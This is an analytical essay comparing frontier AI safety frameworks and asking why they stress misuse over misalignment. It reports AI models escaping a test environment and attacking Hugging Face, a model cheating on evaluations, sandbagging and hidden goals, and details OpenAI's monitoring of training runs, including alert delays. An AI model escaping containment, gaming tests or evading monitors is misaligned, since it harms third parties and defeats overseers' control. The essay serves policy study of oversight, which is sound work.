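The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked category | Critical level and a lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Research category | Covered by the same levels |
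| Cyberattacks | None | Tracked category | Critical level |
| Manipulation of people | None | Handled outside the framework | Critical level, still exploratory |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Tracked category | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned models | One threshold | Four research categories | Tracked level |

The word "tracked" is confusing because OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it differently. OpenAI uses it for the dangers it takes most seriously, for which it sets thresholds and protections. Google DeepMind uses it for the lower of its two tiers, where the possible harm is significant but not severe.

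Only Google DeepMind has a threshold that covers nuclear weapons. Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 referred to CBRN weapons in general, but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. The frameworks therefore cover nuclear weapons less than biological weapons, even though people compare AI with nuclear weapons most often. One plausible reason is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting plutonium or enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

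### What Anthropic promises at each threshold

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the steps it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and the steps it thinks every frontier developer should take.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as the level 3 measures it activated in May 2025, including rewards for people who find ways around its filters. If a model could do the work of the few experts able to develop new weapons, the company will extend these protections to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

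The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. The same model might fall below the threshold when it only answers customers' questions and exceed it when it writes the code that trains its successor. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe, most likely because nobody notices it.

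For this threshold, Anthropic plans only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its regular Risk Reports. The measures that might prevent sabotage, such as limiting what models can access and reviewing their code, are among the recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet those recommendations but doesn't guarantee it. It does promise either to maintain any protection it describes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, which creates a weak obligation to keep those protections.

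Anthropic's strictest rules on misalignment take effect at its threshold for automated research, which the company said in November 2026 it had met. Besides keeping central logs, it must systematically assess Claude's tendencies, partly by examining the model's internal workings, and test whether its own auditing methods can be fooled. It must also publish the results and submit them to outside review. Because AI systems might by this stage be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether their models have tampered with the evidence.

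### From self-copying to sabotage

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would no longer automatically apply stronger protections, but it promised to speed up its work on them. The company said it had set the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. According to Anthropic, once a model reached the lower level, the company would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It would therefore not have to make a public argument about misalignment for less capable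 models.

In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. By then its filters for biological weapons had been running for nine months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, acknowledged that its policy had so far come into force mainly to address "high-stakes human misuse". This is good evidence that the company's rules prioritized misuse over misalignment in practice, since it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the imbalance.

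Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice for duties it might have later, and published a review by METR alongside it. Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised similar reports on all clearly more capable frontier models, because it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold. The 2026 rewrite made risk reports routine, and misaligned systems now have their own threshold.

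Anthropic clearly weakened the checkpoint, a rule about misalignment, while it was preparing protections against misuse. But its stated reason was that it had set the threshold too low, not that biological weapons mattered more. The new threshold also covers dangers that the old one missed, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work without copying itself.

### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For biology and chemistry, a High rating requires security controls and, if the company releases the model, protections against misuse.

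OpenAI also lists five "research categories", which could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The others are closer to misalignment: working independently for long periods, deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"), replicating and adapting without help, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI said it was developing tests and threat models for all five categories, but it set no thresholds for them that would require protections.

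Misalignment enters OpenAI's Preparedness Framework indirectly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. This makes some sense, because a model that can break into other people's computers may be able to escape from its developer's. The analysis also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

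That gap became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model not yet released.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It also required stronger barriers between the internet and any software that runs code written by a model.

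OpenAI used to monitor mainly the training runs it considered riskiest, so some runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models above a certain level of ability. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or piece of a word it produces. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity being detected. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm or pause the run.

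A model could therefore keep going for an hour after the system first detected a problem, which is a long time for software that can hack. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, so monitoring a job that uses 10,000 chips would take roughly 2,000 more.

A category that usually concerns criminals using a chatbot had helped to produce stricter controls on the model itself. OpenAI conceded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework and promised to revise the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of frontier reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. Ideally, they would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal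 does not address the nuclear industry's concern with people who divert material. Its guidelines include how to investigate misalignment incidents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar division by stage. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release.

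The law had already moved OpenAI somewhat in this direction. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it complies with legal requirements, while describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers some models used only inside the company, where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase nearly identical to the one in California's law.

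### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added that a company spokesperson denied it, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the new arrangement. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. In its August 18 post on pacing development, OpenAI promises changes to the Preparedness Framework but doesn't mention the team.

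The spokesperson's three subjects match the framework's three tracked categories, which don't include misalignment. OpenAI has separate alignment researchers, so someone may still have been responsible for addressing it. But splitting the work by subject makes it easier to miss a danger that spans subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to interfere with its own training.

### Google DeepMind's stealth level

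Google DeepMind has reorganized how its framework treats misalignment in every version. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second version, in February 2025, addressed misuse and "deceptive alignment", according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' goals while hiding its own.

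That September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated misuse, AI research and misalignment as three separate risks. Axios covered the update under the headline *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The update also added harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind defined as a form of misuse. Version 3.1 then merged misalignment with AI research and introduced the lower tier of tracked levels.

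Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment concerns "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from important uses inside Google. If that risk is unacceptable, the company must add protections, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before acting.

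This level can apply even if Google DeepMind hasn't shown that a model has bad goals. The company may also accept the risk without further protections against misaligned behavior if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgment is much harder to check than whether a filter works. Critical levels also require a safety case, but the only critical levels in this part of the framework concern AI that accelerates or automates AI research.

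Google DeepMind's framework requires protections against misuse only when the company releases a model to outsiders. It is stricter about misalignment in that it also requires protections for high-risk uses within the company. Neither kind of protection is a condition for continuing to develop the model. This leaves a gap at the stage where OpenAI tightened its monitoring in 2026.

Google DeepMind may also take competitors into account when it decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, releasing its own may add little risk, because an attacker could use the other one. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for information available from a rival's frontier model. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't list this consideration among those for judging protections against misalignment, where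 it would make less sense, because a competitor's misaligned model doesn't make Google's own model any less likely to sabotage the company.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends its strongest security for models that could automate AI research, not for those that could help with weapons. The company reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. A model that can do AI research would be more attractive to powerful thieves, who could use it to develop something much more dangerous.

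### How exact the triggers are

The thresholds for weapons are vague about how much help is too much, but they describe the attacker, so testers can recruit people with a similar background and measure how well they perform.

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends on whether people rely "highly" on a model, whether its access is "extensive" and whether its capacity for subterfuge is at least "moderate". Two careful assessors could disagree about all three. Google DeepMind's threshold is easier to apply because a model meets it if the company can't rule the danger out. Vague thresholds aren't necessarily lenient, but an outsider will struggle to show that a company has wrongly said a model is below one.

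A threshold can be hard to apply even when it includes numbers. Of Anthropic's four thresholds, only the one for automated research has any. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost would reach it, even if the rate of progress had not doubled. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026 and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

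The July revision addressed a case in which AI progress would have fallen to half its usual speed because researchers had run out of easy improvements, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even though AI would be responsible for half the progress, because overall progress had not accelerated. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but it would be a poor way to measure how much the company depends on models that might be misaligned, since that dependence could be very high here.

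Google DeepMind says tests for misuse need a margin of safety, because outsiders may put more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than its developer put into testing it. It treats automated research differently, because nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up Google's own research. The company can therefore also look at how much faster its work is going.

### What runs every day and what fills the reports

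Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons are meant to check conversations as they happen, so they can stop an answer before the user has read all of it. For models used inside the company, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes both monitoring after the fact and measures that can block an action, such as sealed-off test environments, reviews of proposed code changes and security for the models themselves. A protection that works only afterward can be enough if the damage can be undone, but it is less useful against the permanent sabotage that Anthropic fears.

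Misuse is more precisely defined than misalignment, but it is not reliably better controlled, because protections against it can be weaker than they look on paper. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, which led it to retroactively raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

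A rough page count suggests that misalignment no longer gets less space than misuse. According to the contents list of Anthropic's 186-page report, the misalignment section runs from page 17 to at least page 83. Counting both of those pages, that is at least 67 pages, or 36 percent of the report. The rest covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and everything else. In Google DeepMind's framework, counted the same way, misuse takes up four pages, and AI research and misalignment together take up three.

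Page counts are a crude measure, because a company might need many more pages to argue that a model has no hidden goals than to describe a filter that works. The balance may also differ in the reports that accompany individual models. But Anthropic's count would be hard to explain if the company were ignoring misalignment.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behavior without the company knowing. If it were, Anthropic thinks its protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

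The estimated risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the claim about hidden misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a company puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 2 percent. The misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless the company's protections stopped it, which they would do 60 percent of the time. The remaining risk is 0.8 percent (0.02 × 0.4). If the chance were really 10 percent, the same protections would leave a risk of 4 percent, and the company would have no new incident to alert it to the difference.

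The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude has hidden goals, because a model with such goals could have a reason to approve the assessment.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Researchers who scored companies' policies in December 2025 found that the policies centered on preset categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A company that works from a preset list may not look for dangers that aren't on it.

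The scoring came before the newest versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules, which address this only partly. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports how it chose which risks to assess, and Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for new ones. OpenAI's experience suggests that listing more risks would not be enough. It had named "undermining safeguards" as a possible danger more than a year before its models attacked Hugging Face, but had set no threshold for it.

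*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. It criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. This is a bigger problem for misalignment than for misuse, because outsiders can try to get past a public chatbot's filters but can't see how a company uses its models internally.

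In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That October, it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

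The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

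If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, each more capable model weakens the argument that the risk is low, even if its alignment is no worse. A filter against biological weapons must also keep working as models improve, but its developer can keep hiring people to attack it and count how often they succeed. Anthropic has no comparable count of the hidden goals it has failed to find in its models.

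Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR also had extensive private data for its November review of the section on automated research. The reviewers of the misalignment section had started under an earlier arrangement that gave them less access, and they expect different terms in future.

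## Whether the borrowed disasters explain the attention given to misuse

Protections against misuse came into force earlier than protections against misalignment, and companies still define the triggers for misuse protections more exactly. Even if the borrowed disasters led to this difference, that would not explain why people chose disasters caused deliberately as models when there were also many accidents to choose from.

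### Attackers and accidents

| Disaster | Who or what caused it | Intended? | How sudden | Image AI policy took from it | Design AI policy took from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | The US government | Yes | Seconds | Destruction on the largest scale | Proposals for inspectors and compute limits, by way of the IAEA |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A missing air filter at a secret weapons plant | No | Released in a day, deaths over weeks | Almost none | None |
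| Chernobyl, 1986 | A flawed reactor and its operators' mistakes | No | An explosion, then days of fallout | An accident inside a complex organization, used now and then | Reactor-safety tools such as safety cases and near-miss reports, some of them older than the accident |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | A sect | Yes | Minutes | A few fanatics with an AI adviser | None, though uplift tests assume a similar attacker |
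| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Probably a US Army scientist | Yes | Weeks | Little used | None |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | An animal market or a laboratory leak | No | Months | The size of a future pandemic | Biosafety levels, which are older than the pandemic |

Only three of the six disasters were deliberate, yet Hendrycks and his coauthors chose Aum to illustrate the danger of AI and biological weapons, and so did Nielsen. COVID-19 appears in AI policy mostly as a measure of damage, without mention of its cause.

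Sverdlovsk is easy to overlook because the Soviet government lied about it for years. A COVID-19 lab leak is easy to leave out because it is unproven and American politicians fight about it. Neither reason applies to Chernobyl, which is famous and has been the subject of a television series. The series may have made people too afraid of nuclear power, according to a footnote in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a report on a psychology experiment.

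A better explanation is that AI could make some kinds of disaster more frequent but not others. A chatbot might let more people attempt what Aum attempted, but it would not make a maintenance worker more likely to forget to replace a filter. People who ask which kinds of disaster AI could make more frequent will therefore think of attackers. They would think of Chernobyl if they asked what happens when an organization runs a machine it doesn't fully understand.

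Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology also cover risks other than misuse. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the running of nuclear plants. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology partly because of AI-assisted pathogens, cyberattacks and "autonomous agents acting without alignment".

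Security vocabulary may also draw attention to attackers. Companies describe the ways their models could cause harm as "threat models". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids that term because it implies that somebody is making a threat, which isn't true of some AI risks. But Chin also classifies CBRN risk as intentional and human, which leaves out a leak like the one at Sverdlovsk. Chin lists six kinds of protection against intentional harms, including customer checks and stronger security, but two against unintentional harms, which are better accountability and investigating the causes of failures. This count exaggerates the gap because Chin lists further measures for AI agents elsewhere, but it suggests that people have more ready-made ideas for stopping an attacker.

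The six disasters are more alike in speed than in cause. Even COVID-19 took only months to reach most of the world. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, and none of the six closely resembles the gradual kind. If using these disasters as models has narrowed what rule-writers prepare for, it may have done so by favoring sudden harms over slow ones, as the single-incident rule in California's law does.

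### Karnofsky's reasons for starting with weapons

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explained the thinking behind company safety frameworks in a primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank where he was a visiting scholar. He describes "if-then commitments," in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready.

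His example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He argues that few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer of them want to. A model that could stand in for an expert would give that expertise to everyone who wants to make one. He adds that terrorists have tried to cause mass casualties with such weapons before, so past attacks play a small part in his reasoning.

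He also thought such a commitment could appeal to people who disagree about AI, because those who expect the dangerous ability soon would get protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive would have to accept little more than some testing. The approach works for any danger people can define in advance, but a weapon is much easier to define than a bad goal.

That December Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out five criteria for choosing which abilities should trigger protections:

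- there is a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm;
- keeping the risk low could require difficult protections, since a company can simply adopt easy ones at once;
- the damage could be very high, with a real chance of exceeding $100 billion or a substantial chance of exceeding $10 billion;
- testers could design a demanding test for it;
- it might emerge fairly soon.

He proposed six such abilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion and one concerns automating AI research. He gave no separate entry to "rogue AI", his term for an AI system with dangerous goals of its own. He discusses it mainly under AI research, because very rapid progress could produce such a system before anyone knew how to prevent it. He mentions evading human oversight only in a list of further possibilities.

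Karnofsky wanted companies to have a plan for preventing and detecting rogue AI by the time AI could greatly accelerate research, preferably one that most alignment researchers supported. But he called the risk "speculative and highly debatable" and the science of detecting it young. He also left some abilities off his list because another ability on it would give early warning of them.

He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That interest could have inclined him to focus on misuse, because filtering what users ask costs an AI company less than stopping work on a model it can't trust. But his commitments would also have required delays, and he called for regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves.

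### How past disasters could have tilted the rules

Karnofsky's papers contain better evidence for the charge than critics who make it usually offer. He describes analysts who study historical catastrophes and estimate how the risk would change if more people could cause similar ones. This is a sensible way to make a speculative danger less speculative, but it only covers misuse. If an analyst starts with Aum and multiplies the number of capable sects, no step in the calculation can account for a model's own goals.

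Past disasters also supply the damage estimates. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion, which is 138 times Karnofsky's higher threshold of $100 billion. His example for cyberattacks is the 2017 NotPetya malware, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, just enough to reach his lower threshold. He admits the case for including cyberattacks is weaker. Rogue AI has no comparable figure, so any list that requires a damage estimate will tend to leave it out.

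This would bias the list even if Karnofsky found a pandemic no more vivid than a rogue AI, because he needed a number and only the pandemic had one.

Voters may also draw politicians' attention to misuse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how registered US voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios. Relative to other risks, voters considered misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, more damaging and more likely than the experts did. A politician who followed voters would emphasize misuse more than one who followed experts. The survey cannot show where voters got this view, which may come from news about ordinary crime as much as from Hiroshima or Aum.

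### What framing experiments have found

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, argues that metaphors can influence a technology at five stages, from its invention to its regulation. This is hard to test because nobody can rerun the drafting of a law with a different metaphor. Researchers have instead tested how ordinary people respond to different messages.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* is the most relevant study. Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as a biased facial-recognition system, a deepfake or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Half of the stories were about one victim and half used statistics. The researchers measured each person's concern before and after reading.

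Every story increased concern, and the stories about one person increased it significantly more, although the difference was probably small (a coefficient of 0.06). Readers found those stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for most of the difference. A figure caption in the write-up reverses the direction for vividness, apparently by mistake. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was also the only one about a hypothetical future event, so a vivid misuse story can apparently raise concern even if the event hasn't happened. But the story topics the researchers name don't include an AI system pursuing its own goals, so the study can't show whether an equally vivid story about that would have raised concern as much.

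Pictures seem to matter less than text. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment in a nationally representative US survey in 2021. People who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. Images of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, though their effect depended on the text shown with them.

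Campaigners have found it hard to persuade people with warnings about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst with every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. The 2023 statement's comparison with nuclear war may have shaped public opinion, but it has not made extinction the most persuasive subject.

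None of these studies isolates the effect of comparing AI to a particular disaster. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) surveyed 2,544 American adults about nuclear power and varied which analogy they saw. A similar study of AI could give one group a comparison with Aum, another a comparison with Chernobyl and a third no comparison, then ask everyone how to divide a safety budget between misuse and misalignment. No such experiment seems to exist yet, so the claim that disaster comparisons shift attention toward misuse remains a guess.

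### Rival explanations

Misuse is easier to measure than a model's hidden goals. In his fourth criterion, Karnofsky asks for a test close to the real danger. For weapons, he describes a test that gives amateurs a safe task as hard as making the weapon and checks whether a model can get them through it. For more expert attackers, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. That design, borrowed from the nuclear field, applies to people who want a weapon, and nobody has an equivalent for hidden goals.

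Misuse is also easier to blame on someone, but this explains less of the attention it gets than it seems to. Prosecutors can charge a person who releases a pathogen, whereas a court can't imprison a model, and suing its developer for negligence requires some agreement about what a careful developer would have done. But companies wrote their early safety frameworks voluntarily and didn't have to prove anyone's guilt, and those frameworks still gave misuse more priority than later laws do.

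Agreement between parties may have mattered more in Congress. The 2024 Senate framework, which covered only weapons and cyberattacks, came from two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent. Terrorism is an easy subject for such a group because neither party has a constituency that favors it. But AI that eludes human control could also worry both parties. By September 2026, senators from both were separately questioning OpenAI about its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

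The simplest explanation for the attention given to misuse is that a model will probably become useful to an attacker before it becomes very dangerous on its own. A terrorist supplies the motive, the physical labor and the laboratory, and needs only advice from the model. A misaligned model has to do much more by itself, including finding a way to act and keeping people from noticing. Events at Anthropic followed this order. The company activated its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025, but did not announce until November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, which triggers its strictest rules on misalignment.

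The measurement and timing explanations fit the company frameworks best, and Karnofsky gives both as reasons in advance. Past disasters could still have played a role, because a danger is easier to measure if somebody has tried to cause it before and testers know which steps were hard.

### What the charge predicts

Memorable disasters do not easily explain why frontier AI rules give cyberattacks so much attention. No cyberattack is as well known as Hiroshima, and although NotPetya was expensive, few people outside the field could describe it. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Code all give cyberattacks the same standing as biological weapons. Anthropic, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, is an exception. Since most cyberattacks are misuse, their prominence is consistent with a bias toward misuse.

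Anthropic's thresholds no longer mention nuclear weapons, and OpenAI only studies them, probably because a chatbot can't supply plutonium. If the vividness of a danger decided whether the rules covered it, nuclear weapons should have been the last to be dropped. In a US poll reported by Rethink Priorities, 42 percent of people chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, and only 8 percent chose a pandemic.

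Borrowed designs don't seem to explain the attention given to misuse either. Anthropic based its safety levels on a system for preventing accidents, but by 2025 the protections in force were mostly against misuse.

A defender of the charge could make the weaker claim that past disasters drew attention to weapons in general, and that practical considerations then determined which weapons received it. This claim is plausible but much harder to test.

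Misalignment is the most complicated case. The rules covered it from the beginning, before there was much evidence of it, but the early rules on it seldom required much. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a US executive order of late 2023 named three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Anthropic's policy that year had a threshold for self-copying.

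Those rules became stricter as evidence accumulated, without any incident that most people would have heard of. In its late 2024 policy, Anthropic described an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals as a future risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this behavior in one of the company's own models a couple of months later. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its framework in February 2025, and the European Code and California's law followed within the year.

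More evidence came in 2026, when METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities, according to Fortune (2026). That year, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos also broke out of a sealed test environment, but its testers had told it to try, so the escape was stronger evidence of ability than of a bad goal.

Misalignment then gained a concrete example of its own. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit vulnerable software when they hacked the systems around the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the incident the first real case of losing control of an AI, and many called it a "warning shot".

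The incident happened during a study of political messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack. Many were horrified, and risks they would have dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

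This evidence is suggestive at best, because Engagious does not give the number of participants, did not assign them at random and changed other parts of the script too. In August, for example, the script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. Still, the result is what the psychology of availability would predict, and here it favored concern about misalignment.

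Engagious also found that, even in July, participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This counts against the importance of images, since participants may not have needed a convincing disaster to support at least these policies.

Companies, whose staff read the research, may have acted on its results alone, while politicians may have needed an event. That would explain why the company frameworks changed in 2025 and the White House Accord, with its clause on unintended hacking, came only after the escapes of 2026. California is the exception, because its legislators acted without waiting for an event.

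### What attention to misuse costs

Some protections work against both dangers. Strong security for a model's file makes it harder for a spy to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that such security would help against many threats, including some that nobody has thought of. Incident reports are useful whoever caused the incident, and tests of dangerous knowledge help against both dangers if the model isn't failing them deliberately.

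Other protections help with only one danger. Filtering users' questions and checking customers' identities do nothing about a model's own goals. Even good security against theft of the model file would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models carried it out from OpenAI's own systems.

This makes spending hard to classify. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on filters and customer checks, $30 million on security and $20 million on alignment research. If security counts only as protection against misuse, misuse gets $80 million and misalignment gets $20 million. If it counts toward both, misalignment gets $50 million and the misuse total stays the same. Cutting the filters by $10 million would help with misalignment only if the company then spent the money on that problem, and experts on pathogens can't easily become experts on the inner workings of models.

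OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to showing that a protection against misalignment was left out because misuse took priority. It called only for further study of the risk that models would undermine safeguards, and the next year OpenAI's models did roughly that. But OpenAI said it chose further study because the danger didn't yet meet its criteria. It could also have contained its test environments more strictly while keeping all its biological protections.

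Collman and colleagues think the problem is more basic than how companies divide their attention. They wrote in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, but the views are their own. They examined five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, focusing on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, which they considered stronger than the others.

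Collman and colleagues compare developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones you still can't detect. The frameworks mostly dealt with risks that companies could already detect. Anthropic, for instance, left out highly persuasive models because it did not understand the risk well enough, but promised to make a compelling case that it was overlooking no substantial danger. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has imagined, and to stop when it exceeds the benefits.

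On this view, adding misalignment to a list of weapons would not be enough, because companies should not be working from a list in the first place. The alternative that Collman and colleagues propose also borrows from other fields, but mainly from those concerned with accidents. Oil companies investigate near misses to find risks they had not recorded, and NASA publishes its estimates of the odds of catastrophic failure. NASA can base its estimates on a long record of launches, whereas an AI company's estimate of the risk from unimagined dangers would be close to a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this and say that companies should publish the guess and revise it as they learn more. Publishing it would at least let outsiders see how much of a company's confidence depended on that guess.

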